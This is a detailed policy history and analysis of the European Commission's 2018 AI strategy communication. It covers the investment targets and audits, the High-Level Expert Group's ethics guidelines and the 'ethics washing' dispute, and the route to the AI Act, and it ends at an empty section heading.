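# The European Commission's 2018 communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe"

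## What did the Commission propose in April 2018, and what future did it foresee?

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) was the European Union's first strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 25 April 2018 as COM(2018) 237. The nineteen-page document proposed to raise investment in AI, prepare workers and schools for its effects, and create an ethical and legal framework for it. It is a communication, the form in which the Commission states its plans to the other EU institutions. Communications have no legal force, so the proposals could take effect only through later budgets, later laws or voluntary action by the EU's then 28 member states.

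### Origins

The European Council, where the member states' heads of state and government meet, invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018. The invitation appears in its conclusions of 19 October 2017, which deal mostly with migration, defence and foreign affairs and cover AI in part of one bullet point, alongside blockchain. There the European Council (2017) also called for "a sense of urgency" and insisted on high standards of data protection, digital rights and ethics. Some of the urgency probably came from a report McKinsey had written for a digital summit in Tallinn three weeks earlier, which placed Europe behind the United States and China. Ulnicane (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*, notes that the Commission later cited the report in three of its main AI documents.

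In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked for legislation on robots and suggested that the most advanced ones might one day become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. More than 200 researchers, industry leaders and lawyers objected in an open letter. The Commission replied to the Parliament by promising a comprehensive strategy, as Ulnicane recounts, but the strategy left out legal personhood for robots.

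On 10 April 2018, fifteen days before the communication was published, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania did not sign. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence* that a Commission official attributed the absence of Cyprus, Greece and Romania to procedure. The signatories agreed to work together on industrial capacity, on social and economic change, and on law and ethics. These are also the communication's three aims, which appear to predate the declaration. Agence Europe had already described a leaked draft of the strategy with the same three parts, and the responsible commissioner, Mariya Gabriel, welcomed the declaration as confirmation of what her staff were working on. The signing added cautious political backing, with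 governments promising to "consider" allocating research money and to "exchange views" on legal frameworks.

Other countries' plans also motivated the European Commission. It cited a US strategy and the roughly €970 million the US government spent on unclassified AI research in 2016. It also cited China's plan for global leadership by 2030 and a new €1.7 billion technology park in Beijing. Within the EU, it pointed to France, which had presented a national strategy on 29 March 2018 and announced €1.5 billion over five years. It encouraged every member state to write its own strategy.

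### The definition and the three aims

The Commission defined AI as "systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking actions", with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. Such systems may be pure software, like a voice assistant or a spam filter, or built into hardware, like a drone or a self-driving car. The definition is circular because it doesn't say what counts as intelligent. It was still serviceable, and later EU documents quoted and expanded it.

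The Commission's first aim was to build technological and industrial capacity and spread AI through the economy. It set a target of €20 billion in public and private investment by the end of 2020 and planned support for research centres. It also planned an "AI-on-demand platform", a single access point for data, computing power, tools and algorithms. It wanted small firms to reach the platform through Digital Innovation Hubs, regional advice centres of which more than 400 already existed. In the Commission's example, a small maker of metal car parts asks its hub for help. Experts visit the factory, study the production process, propose a use of AI and install it, and the EU pays part of the cost. To make more data available, the Commission proposed a revised directive on the re-use of public sector information and a support centre for data sharing.

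For the ethical and legal framework, the Commission promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018, a task it then gave to the High-Level Expert Group. It also promised an open forum, the European AI Alliance, where companies, unions and civil society could comment. By mid-2019 it would report on gaps in the safety and liability rules and issue guidance on the Product Liability Directive, under which producers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. The Commission undertook to watch developments and review existing law "if necessary", but it did not propose a law on AI.

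### Jobs and skills

The remaining aim, preparing for social and economic change, was based on a moderate view of automation. The European Commission expected some jobs to appear, others to disappear and most to change, but it did not estimate how many. It expected AI to take over repetitive or dangerous work, such as cleaning industrial pipes, and to help doctors with diagnosis. In an ageing society, AI might also keep more people in work, including people with disabilities. The Commission's main worry was inequality. Earlier digital technology had mostly automated middle-skilled jobs, but the Commission, citing the OECD, thought AI could affect low-skilled jobs more and so widen gaps between people, regions and industries.

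The Commission therefore identified three tasks. All Europeans needed basic digital skills, which a third of the workforce lacked. Workers in the most exposed jobs, including the self-employed, needed retraining and access to social protection. Europe also needed more specialists. It had at least 350,000 vacancies for information and communication technology professionals, even though the number of these professionals had grown by 5% a year since 2011.

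The trouble was that education and labour policy belong to the member states. Most of what the Commission offered was therefore support:

- retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation, with money from the European Social Fund. They would build on an existing partnership of firms, unions and universities that covered five sectors (cars, maritime technology, space, textiles and tourism), with six more to follow, among them steel and construction;
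- a foresight report on AI in education, pilot projects to predict training needs, and an expert report on the labour market;
- traineeships in advanced digital skills from 2018 to 2020, and AI content in the courses that the European Institute of Innovation and Technology supports;
- a wider remit for the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helped workers whose jobs had moved abroad, so that it could also help those who lost work to digitisation and automation.

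Most of the funding for this was already in place. The Commission cited €27 billion for skills from the EU's structural funds for 2014 to 2020, of which only €2.3 billion was specifically for digital skills. The change to the Globalisation Adjustment Fund came closest to a new instrument for people who lose their jobs, but the Commission said only that it "intends" to make it.

Trade unionists doubted that retraining would be enough. In Social Europe's *Trade Unions And A Completely Different World Of Work*, the journalist Kate Holman reported from a union conference where Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, said his answer to automation was "Just one word: skills". Luc Triangle, who led the industrial workers' federation IndustriAll, replied that new skills are of no use where there are no jobs, and gave the example of Bulgarian miners who had no other work nearby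 after their pit closed. Others asked whether governments and employers would pay for retraining. At an event reported by WiredGov, Mady Delvaux, who had steered the Parliament's work on robots, said that sharing out the wealth from AI, a problem that training does not address, would be "more complicated than the technology itself".

### Two conditional futures

The 2018 communication outlines two possible futures for the EU, though the Commission did not present them as a forecast as such. The Commission warned that without more investment, the EU risked missing the opportunities of AI, losing talent to other countries and becoming "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". If its members acted together, the EU could become a leader in the field "in its own way and based on its values".

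The evidence for the first future was McKinsey's estimate of investment in AI in 2016, which the Commission converted into euros.

| Region | McKinsey's estimate | The Commission's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | $3–4 billion | €2.4–3.2 billion |
| Asia | $8–12 billion | €6.5–9.7 billion |
| North America | $15–23 billion | €12.1–18.6 billion |

On these figures, North America invested five to six times as much as Europe, and Asia about three times as much. The uncertainty in the ranges is too small to close the gap. It is less clear what the figures measure, because their label changed as they were repeated. McKinsey, as Ulnicane quotes it, wrote of "external AI investment", which normally means money from outside investors and excludes what firms spend on their own research. The Commission called the same numbers "private investments". Associated Press' *EU wants 28 nation bloc to invest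 $24B in AI*, reporting Ansip's case for catching up, called them "corporate investment" and changed North America to the US. The figures support the claim that Europe had a weaker market for funding AI companies, but they are poor evidence of how much AI work went on inside European industry.

The Commission supported its hopeful view of the future by listing Europe's strengths. Europe had 32 of the 100 research institutions with the most-cited AI papers, against 30 in the United States and 15 in China. It made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots, and it was home to three of the largest makers of industrial robots, KUKA, ABB and Comau. The claim about robot makers is weaker than it looks, because ABB has its headquarters in Switzerland, outside the EU, and KUKA had belonged to the Chinese appliance maker Midea since 2017. If Europe already led in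 cited research but trailed far behind in investment, more research alone would do little to close the gap. The Commission partly recognised this in its strong emphasis on bringing results to market.

### What the picture takes for granted

The whole strategy is built around a comparison of AI with steam and electricity. Ansip led with it in the European Commission's press release that day, *Artificial intelligence*. The comparison treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose benefits come as ordinary firms adopt it over a long period, and it offers the reassurance that earlier upheavals in work ended well. This view was convenient for Europe because, if wide use matters more than being first, a continent strong in manufacturing, transport and healthcare can do well without the biggest technology companies.

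Slow adoption by small firms was also a major concern for the Commission. Small and medium-sized enterprises make up 99% of EU businesses, but in 2017 only one in five was highly digitised and only 10% used big data analytics, compared with 25% of large companies. The Commission therefore proposed the hubs, the platform and the test sites.

The Commission described data as the "raw material" for AI. It reasoned that machine learning finds patterns in examples, so more examples reveal subtler patterns, and it noted that China had 800 million internet users. Europe could not match that supply of personal data, and its privacy law limited efforts to do so, so the Commission turned to public, scientific and industrial data. It treated computing power, including high-performance computers and specialised chips, as supporting infrastructure that the EU was already building.

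The boldest of the four assumptions concerns trust. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was to apply from 25 May 2018, and the Commission held that an approach based on the Union's values "creates a competitive edge". This is plausible, because people use a product more when they trust it, and firms invest more when rules are predictable. But the Commission gave no figures and no example of a European company that had won customers this way. This assumption had the least support of the four, yet it was the most important, because Europe's "own way" could make it a leader only if the assumption was true.

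The Commission did not estimate what AI systems would be able to do by a given year. The one large projection, in a footnote, came from a 2013 McKinsey study, which put the economic impact of robots, self-driving vehicles and the automation of knowledge work at €6.5–12 trillion a year by 2025. The Commission also did not discuss general AI, meaning a system able to do most of what people can do, or AI that surpasses them, although the idea was known. The union federation industriAll Europe (2019) expressly limited its response to "weak" AI, which performs narrowly limited tasks, and the Parliament named general AI in its resolution of the same year. The Commission did express a view about the limits of the technology in the passage on skills, where it listed critical thinking, creativity and management among abilities that "cannot be replaced by any machine". It gave no argument for this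 view, though its advice on what people should learn depended on it.

The 2018 communication is a policy statement that contains a scenario, not a foresight exercise. A foresight exercise sets out several ways a technology might develop, identifies what would drive each one, and tests a policy against all of them. The communication assumes a single path for the technology, and its two futures differ only in whether Europe takes the Commission's advice. It gives no probabilities for them and no signs that would show which one was coming true. The Commission did order a foresight report on education, but for the technology as a whole it promised monitoring, through benchmarks of current capabilities and an "AI index".

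### Reception in 2018

Expectations in Brussels were modest. Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy*, based on the leaked draft, described a plan to encourage the technology while guarding against abuses. After publication, Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that the communication was relatively well received by groups including the technology industry, the employers' federation BusinessEurope, the accountants' body ACCA and the European Trade Union Confederation.

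In June, national leaders invited the Commission to work with member states on what became the Coordinated Plan, "building on its recent communication", according to RI-LINKS2UA's *European Council* (2018), a research project's reprint of the conclusions. They passed no judgement on the communication's contents. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, supported the industrial aims but went further on law. In *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, the EESC called for a clear, harmonised and mandatory legal framework. The European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, a resolution passed by 572 votes to 54 in February 2019, supported investment but urged caution about any single law on AI, on the ground that the term covers too many different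 things, though members did ask the Commission to consider a European regulatory agency for AI.

Consumer groups were the first to dissent. In *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), the European consumer organisation BEUC agreed that the Commission had identified the right dangers, such as discrimination and loss of control over data, but regretted that it had made no clear commitment to update safety and liability law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the digital rights group Access Now called the European strategies "mostly PR packages" for the time being. Its main point was that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can be enforced, while ethics cannot.

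A commentator who had seen a draft made the opposite criticism. In Politico's *Europe’s AI delusion*, he complained that the text was "fully defensive", that only two of its fourteen pages covered building capacity, and that its drafters did not understand what AI would mean for war. The published version fits this description less well because it covers capacity first, in about six of its nineteen pages, though it still mentions military uses only in a passing clause.

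Scholars objected to the rhetoric of such documents more than to their measures. Bareis and Katzenbach (2018), in *Global AI race*, studied the French, American and Chinese strategies and found government papers on AI full of "grandiose ambitions and rather vague specifications". Dignum, in *There is no AI*, called talk of an AI race "both wrong and dangerous". Ulnicane traces the European fear of falling behind back to the 1950s, and cites the economist Paul Krugman's objection that countries do not compete as companies do, because one country's gain need not be another's loss.

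The best reply to the scholars is that the Commission could not order 28 governments to spend or to retrain anyone, so it had to persuade them, and a shared story about the future is one way to do that. af Malmborg (2021), in *EU's Artificial intelligence policy*, similarly treats narratives as instruments that help many actors settle on one course. That course was not purely a race. Christian Djeffal, in Verfassungsblog's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), likened the April declaration to the coal and steel community of the 1950s, in which former enemies pooled a strategic industry. The charge of vagueness also applies only partly to the EU. The Commission promised an alliance by July 2018, ethics guidelines and a plan with the member states by December, and liability guidance by mid-2019, all specific enough to check whether it kept them.

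The objections from BEUC and Access Now are harder to answer. The Commission could say that it was still assessing the liability rules and that legislating before it had finished would have been premature. That is a fair defence of the order of the work, given that the Parliament itself was wary of a general law, but the Commission's approach gave consumers nothing to rely on in the meantime.

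## Were the investment targets met?

The Commission never settled what counts as investment. The EU almost certainly missed its first target if only research and development (R&D) counts, as in the Commission's own baseline, but easily passed it if spending on skills, software and equipment counts as well.

### The targets and the sum behind them

In 2018, the European Commission aimed for public and private investment in AI to total at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and then to exceed €20 billion a year over the following decade. Some later Commission material merges these two targets into €20 billion a year by 2020. The 2020 target cannot have been annual, because the Commission expected investment to grow to about €7 billion a year, which comes to a little more than €20 billion over 2018, 2019 and 2020.

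The Commission started from an estimate that spending on AI R&D in the EU was €4–5 billion in 2017. It based this on its own budget, in which AI had taken about 13% of spending on computing research since 2014, and assumed that governments and companies devoted a similar share of their computing research to AI. At 13%, the estimate implies total computing R&D of roughly €31–38 billion. The assumption is weakest for companies, which account for about €4 billion of the estimate, because there is no particular reason to expect a software firm to divide its research budget as an EU grant programme does.

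If investment had stayed at this level, it would have totalled €12–15 billion over three years, so the first target required an extra €5–8 billion. The second was much more demanding because it required roughly tripling the rate the Commission hoped to reach by 2020.

The Commission offered €1.5 billion from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020. It described this as an increase of about 70% and expected it to bring in €2.5 billion more through existing partnerships with industry in fields such as robotics and big data. That left about €16 billion, four-fifths of the target, to come from governments and firms that the Commission did not control. It assumed they would "make similar investment efforts", and its one example was France's €1.5 billion over five years. If spread evenly, the French money would have provided about €0.9 billion by the end of 2020.

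### The Coordinated Plan

The Coordinated Plan, which the Commission and the member states agreed in December 2018, was supposed to bring in the rest of the investment. The European Court of Auditors counted 60 actions in it, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states, in *EU:s ambitioner i fråga om artificiell intelligens* (2024), the Swedish edition of its special report on the EU's AI plans. Every member state was to publish a national AI strategy by June 2019. A group of national officials would coordinate the work, and the Commission would develop common indicators and review progress every year. The plan did not bind the member states or say how much of the €20 billion each should provide.

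Ten countries, including the UK, had national AI strategies by the deadline, and five of those had published theirs before the plan existed. Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none in mid-2023. Of the 20 national authorities that replied to the auditors' survey, only nine had multi-year targets for public spending on AI.

Monitoring also fell short. Instead of yearly reviews, the Commission produced a single internal progress report, in 2022. It covered only the Commission's own actions, and 20 of the 38 due by then were late. The indicators consisted of a one-off index, also from 2022. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, did not start collecting data on firms' use of AI until 2021.

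The Commission revised the plan in 2021. It grouped the actions under four aims and chose seven priority sectors: the environment, health, robotics, the public sector, home affairs, mobility and agriculture. It also announced €7 billion for AI from two EU programmes for 2021–2027, Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for infrastructure and adoption. The emphasis moved from writing national strategies to carrying them out. But the Commission left the investment targets unchanged and set no date or method for the next revision.

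### What the Joint Research Centre counted

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published three estimates of AI investment through its AI Watch project. Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020) developed the method in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*. Like the Commission in 2018, they treated AI as a general-purpose technology, so they counted the cost of both inventing it and putting it to use.

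The calculation has two steps. The researchers first collect national statistics on ten kinds of spending, in four groups: skills, R&D, data and equipment, and intangible assets such as design and branding. They then multiply each by an estimate of AI's share:

AI investment = sum over all items of (total spending on the item × AI's share of it)

The researchers estimate the share of spending that counts as AI investment from indirect evidence. For software, they use AI's share of the world's computing patents, which is 1.31% in the upper estimate. If a Portuguese hospital spends €100,000 on software, €1,310 counts as AI investment in that estimate, whatever the software does. For university teachers' pay, they use the share of degree programmes that specialise in AI. The upper figure in each published range is based on patents and publications from 2010 to 2018, and the lower one on data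 going back to 2000, when AI was a smaller part of both. The ranges are therefore not margins of error.

The second report, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* (2021), covered 2019. The third, by Evas, Sipinen and colleagues in *AI Watch* (2022), added 2020 and revised the earlier years. Some of the figures in the last column are derived from the totals and growth in these reports.

| Year | First published estimate | Third report |
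|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €7.0–8.4 billion (with the UK) | €7.4–8.2 billion |
| 2019 | €7.9–9.0 billion | €10.6–12.5 billion |
| 2020 | €12.7–16.0 billion | €12.7–16.0 billion |

The estimate for 2019 rose by more than a third between the second report and the third, and estimated growth in that year rose from 39% to 43–51%. Most of the change seems to come from R&D, the item closest to what the Commission measured in 2018. The earlier method used patents alone to estimate AI's share of R&D. Evas and colleagues averaged patents with scientific publications, because many AI techniques cannot be patented. This change of method more than quadrupled the R&D estimate for 2019, from €0.8–0.9 billion in the second report, about 10% of the total, to the roughly €3.9 billion implied by the third.

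Some of the growth also comes from accounting. Ireland's estimated AI investment tripled in 2019, and Evas and colleagues link the size of such Irish figures to multinationals moving assets and sales revenue to their Irish subsidiaries.

### A verdict for each definition

On the broad measure, the EU invested about €31–37 billion from 2018 to 2020, far more than the 2018 target of €20 billion. The target included the UK but the later estimates exclude it, so the true margin was wider. The European Court of Auditors accepted that EU investment had exceeded the target.

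This success means little, however, because the EU would have met the target with no growth in investment. On the same measure, investment in 2018 was already above the €7 billion a year that the Commission hoped to reach, and three years at the 2018 level would have produced at least €22 billion.

Investment fell short of the target if only R&D is counted. Even the third report's upper estimate put R&D at about €3.9 billion in 2019 and €4.8 billion in 2020. If 2018 was no higher than 2019, the three-year total was under €13 billion. Including the UK would not have closed the gap, since its AI R&D in 2020 was only about €0.5 billion. The 2020 estimate falls within the Commission's range for 2017, but the two methods differ too much to show that R&D stayed level.

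The R&D reading fits the wording of the 2018 communication better, because the Commission gave a figure for R&D and said that the EU should increase "this investment" to €20 billion. The broad reading has some support, since the Commission also wanted firms to adopt AI and referred elsewhere to "total investments". The auditors complained that the Commission never specified how to measure the target and had no documented assessment to justify it. But a target should measure the same thing as its baseline, which was R&D investment, and by that measure the EU fell well short.

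The second target, €20 billion a year, did not yet apply in 2018 or 2020, but researchers measured progress towards it. Nepelski and Sobolewski calculated that investment in 2018 was 35–42% of the target, and Evas and colleagues calculated 64–80% for 2020. The third report projected more than €30 billion by 2025 if growth continued at a similar pace, so on the broad measure the EU probably passed €20 billion a year early in the decade. The Commission could not confirm this. The project ended in 2022, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page, and the auditors found that the Commission had no comparable data for 2022 or 2023.

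### The audit of May 2024

The European Court of Auditors examined how the Commission coordinated the AI plans from 2018 to 2023 and how it spent EU research money on AI from 2014 to 2022. It left out skills and the text of the AI Act. In its English summary, the court called the plans comprehensive and broadly in line with international best practice, but concluded that coordination with the member states had only "limited effects" and that the investment targets were "too vague and outdated".

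The European Court of Auditors' most quoted finding was that the US lead over the EU in AI investment was more than twice as large in 2020 as in 2018. The comparison is based on Joint Research Centre figures and leaves out most of the skills category, for which there were no comparable US data.

| Year | EU | US | Gap | US as a multiple of EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €4.8 billion | €9.1 billion | €4.3 billion | 1.9 |
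| 2019 | €7.8 billion | €14.1 billion | €6.3 billion | 1.8 |
| 2020 | €10.7 billion | €21.2 billion | €10.5 billion | 2.0 |

The finding is correct, but it makes the EU's performance sound worse than it was. Investment more than doubled in both the EU and the US, so the gap between them did too, while the ratio barely changed. On these figures, the EU kept pace with the US but did not catch up. It still fell short of the Commission's 2018 aim of investment in line with the EU's economic weight and with other continents.

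The auditors also doubted that EU money had attracted much private money. The EU paid 74% of the cost of AI projects under Horizon 2020, against 78% for the programme as a whole. The robotics and big data partnerships reported that companies had invested €4.8 billion alongside them since 2014 and 2015, more than the €4.1 billion planned. But the investment figures came from an anonymous survey, and the auditors could not confirm that they were reliable. The partnership that replaced these two in 2021 had a target of only €1.3 billion for investment by companies.

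The auditors also examined a pilot scheme to finance AI and blockchain firms. Of 20 recipients they picked at random, only six were clearly innovators in either field, and more than half of the scheme's money had gone to companies outside the EU.

The European Commission replied that the Coordinated Plan had evidently succeeded because 23 member states had adopted national strategies. The auditors had reported the same fact by naming the four countries that had none, but they disagreed with the Commission about its importance. The auditors had the better case, because a strategy without a budget adds nothing to investment.

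The auditors recommended that the next plan include national investment targets. The Commission refused, arguing that governments would duplicate each other's work in popular areas such as generative AI and neglect others, and that Europe gains more by pooling money for expensive things like supercomputers. The argument for pooling is reasonable, but the one about duplication is weaker, because a target for how much a country invests need not dictate what it invests in. Counting each lettered part separately, the Commission accepted four of the auditors' eight recommendations and rejected the other four. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) called this an unusually high number of rejections.

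### The clash over EU spending

The Commission came close to its own share of the first target. The auditors found €1.4 billion in AI grants for 2018–2020, against the promised €1.5 billion, although €0.2 billion of this went to recipients outside the EU. For 2021 and 2022 they again found €1.4 billion, €600 million short of the new €2 billion target. They blamed the late start of Horizon Europe, which the EU adopted only in April 2021. The first work programme followed in June, so the Commission signed very few AI grants that year.

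The European Commission claimed instead that it had mobilised more than €3 billion over the same two years. Both figures can be right because the auditors counted grants that the Commission had signed, whereas the Commission counted money in its calls for proposals, when researchers are still applying.

The auditors and the Commission also identified AI projects differently. The auditors searched project titles for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", while the Commission tagged any use of AI in any part of Horizon Europe. A medical project that relies on machine learning but does not mention it in the title would appear only in the Commission's count. This difference probably also explains why the auditors found about €0.4 billion for 2014–2017, when the Commission had reported €1.1 billion.

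The auditors' figure is the better guide to whether the money had reached researchers by the end of 2022, though it probably understates how much research involved AI. Their figures, which use the same method for both periods, also show that average spending rose from under €0.5 billion a year in 2018–2020 to €0.7 billion a year in 2021–2022.

### After the 2018 targets

In its reply to the audit, the Commission conceded that the 2018 target "can no longer serve as a benchmark" because generative AI had made investment surge beyond even the most ambitious projections. It promised a new target based on monitoring with the OECD. In November 2024, the member states' finance ministers repeated the Commission's phrase about the benchmark in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). They asked for "well-founded,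 future-proof" targets and a revised Coordinated Plan, and opposed prescriptive national targets, as the Commission had. Neither institution said whether the EU had met the old targets.

The nearest thing to a replacement is InvestAI, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025. It is a pledge to mobilise €200 billion of public and private money for AI, part of it for AI gigafactories. Investing €20 billion a year for ten years would also come to €200 billion, so the sum is less of an increase than it looks. As in 2018, the Commission depends on others for most of the money.

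The Joint Research Centre's comparison with the US stops at 2020, but Science|Business reported OECD figures for venture capital up to 2023, early in the generative AI boom. That year, AI companies raised €55 billion in the US, €18 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU, where the total had fallen sharply from 2022. The US figure is almost seven times the EU's. In the 2016 estimates that had alarmed the Commission, North America invested five to six times as much as Europe. The comparisons cover slightly different regions and kinds of investment, so they do not prove that the gap widened, but they give no sign that it was closing.

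## How did ethics guidelines lead to the White Paper and the AI Act?

The Commission could arrange the ethics guidelines itself, while most of the €20 billion depended on others, and the draft guidelines came out in December 2018 as promised. By 2024, most of the guidelines' requirements had a counterpart in the AI Act, a binding law that the 2018 communication had not proposed.

The communication had left open the possibility of such a law. The Commission wrote that self-regulation could provide "a first set of benchmarks" for AI, but that public authorities had to keep the legal framework in line with the EU's values and fundamental rights. It also thought people should know whether they are communicating with a machine or a human. It did not explain what would make a review of existing law necessary.

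### The expert group and its guidelines

In the communication, the Commission assigned the guidelines to the European AI Alliance, but a smaller body, the High-Level Expert Group, wrote them. The Commission had already opened a call for members of the group in March 2018, before it published the communication, and it used the communication to make the group part of its strategy. It appointed 52 applicants in June and opened the alliance online the same month.

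In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives in the group, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations, industry had 26 members, half of the group. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group.

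The December draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in its definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. The group left the first part to existing law and worked on the other two. It started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements:

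1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The draft had listed ten requirements. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* described the final framework as more streamlined, with more on how to reconcile conflicting requirements. For example, accuracy can conflict with explanation, since the most accurate system may be the hardest to explain. The group wanted people to be able to demand an explanation when a system significantly affects their lives, even if this makes the system somewhat less accurate.

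To make the requirements usable, the group added a list of questions for developers and for organisations that deploy AI. More than 350 organisations tested the list, and the group published a revised version in July 2020 as a voluntary self-assessment tool.

The group's other main product, its policy and investment recommendations of June 2019, went further. The 33 proposals included stricter rules for riskier systems, a precautionary approach where risks are unacceptable, and a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, objected in 2020 that the group had neglected power, particularly that of the companies that control the data and computing infrastructure on which AI depends. A company can complete an assessment list without giving up any of that control.

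### The "ethics washing" dispute

The sharpest critic, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, was a member of the group. He and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed four, which Klöver and Fanta list: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members pressed the group to delete the term. In the final text the red lines became "concerns", and the group advised developers to weigh and document trade-offs.

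In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He made the charge of "ethics washing" in a newspaper article that April. According to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he regarded "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and saw the ethics debate as decoration for an investment strategy. He also accused companies of using such debates to delay regulation. Haggstrom (2019) agreed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He had worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines that the group did not use.

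Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, also thought the group was too dominated by industry. She blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association DigitalEurope, for the removal of the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the public account of the negotiations comes mostly from people who opposed the removal.

Objections from outside industry also led to cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming so intelligent that they escape human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if these concerns stayed in, and little more than a footnote remained. Metzinger considered the scenarios very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them.

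Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who coordinated the drafting for the Commission, presented the guidelines as a complement to law rather than a substitute for it. The text supports her view, since the group made lawfulness the first condition of trustworthy AI. Even Metzinger called the result "the best in the world on the subject", though he wanted the next Commission to draw the red lines that the group had not.

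The evidence on whether the ethics work delayed legislation is mixed. The group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, which held up the legal work by some months. But in June 2019 it recommended binding rules, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid them. Metzinger was right about what industry members wanted, but he overestimated how much they could prevent.

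### From a pledge to a proposal

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking the European Parliament's votes to become Commission president, pledged to put forward legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days. She took office on 1 December. On 19 February 2020, within the deadline, the Commission published a White Paper to gather views on a law, but did not propose a text.

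The White Paper had two parts. The "ecosystem of excellence" covered research, skills and adoption by firms, and included a lighthouse research centre. The "ecosystem of trust" outlined a law. The Commission proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses only. To count as high-risk, a system would have to be used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use would have to be risky too. A hospital appointment system would meet the first condition but normally not the second, so the new requirements would not apply to it. Recruitment and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector.

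Two of the group's ethicists, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, criticised the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They reported that many members were disappointed and argued that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. According to Peschl, their main complaints were that ethics was almost absent from the White Paper and that the Commission had no plan to train specialists in AI ethics. For companies, though, a short list of enforceable duties was a bigger change than another statement of principles would have been.

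The consultation drew about 1,200 responses. Of the respondents, 42% wanted a new legal framework for AI, 33% thought existing law might need changes, and only 3% considered current law sufficient. Because respondents chose to take part, the figures are weak evidence of wider public opinion. But the Commission could see from them that few organised interests would defend the status quo.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal replaced the two-step test with lists of high-risk products and uses, and added a category of banned practices. The Council and the Parliament then made changes, including a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

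### Which requirements became law?

Five of the seven requirements became duties for high-risk systems in recognisable form, one did so in part, and one remained voluntary.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main duty for high-risk systems | Left to other laws or to choice |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Let a person understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Wider effects on personal autonomy |
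| Robustness and safety | Manage risks; ensure accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Use relevant and representative data (Article 10) | Privacy, under data protection law |
| Transparency | Keep logs and supply clear instructions (Articles 12 and 13) | Little |
| Diversity and fairness | Examine data for bias and correct it (Article 10) | Diverse teams and consultation of those affected |
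| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Document the system and assess it before sale (Articles 11, 17 and 43) | Compensation, under liability law |

The guidelines invited a company selling software for sorting job applications to check whether the software might discriminate. Under the Act, the company must check its training data for bias, record how the system works, and design it so that a recruiter can overrule it. It can't trade one of these duties off against another merely by documenting the choice.

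The Parliament wanted to apply general principles to every AI system, whatever the risk, but that proposal failed in the negotiations. The seven requirements appear together only in the Act's preamble, as non-binding principles.

Some of the red lines returned in the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. The Act allows exceptions to the facial recognition ban for serious cases. It addresses concealed AI through disclosure. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, as the Commission wanted in 2018. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it exempts military uses.

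### How the definition changed

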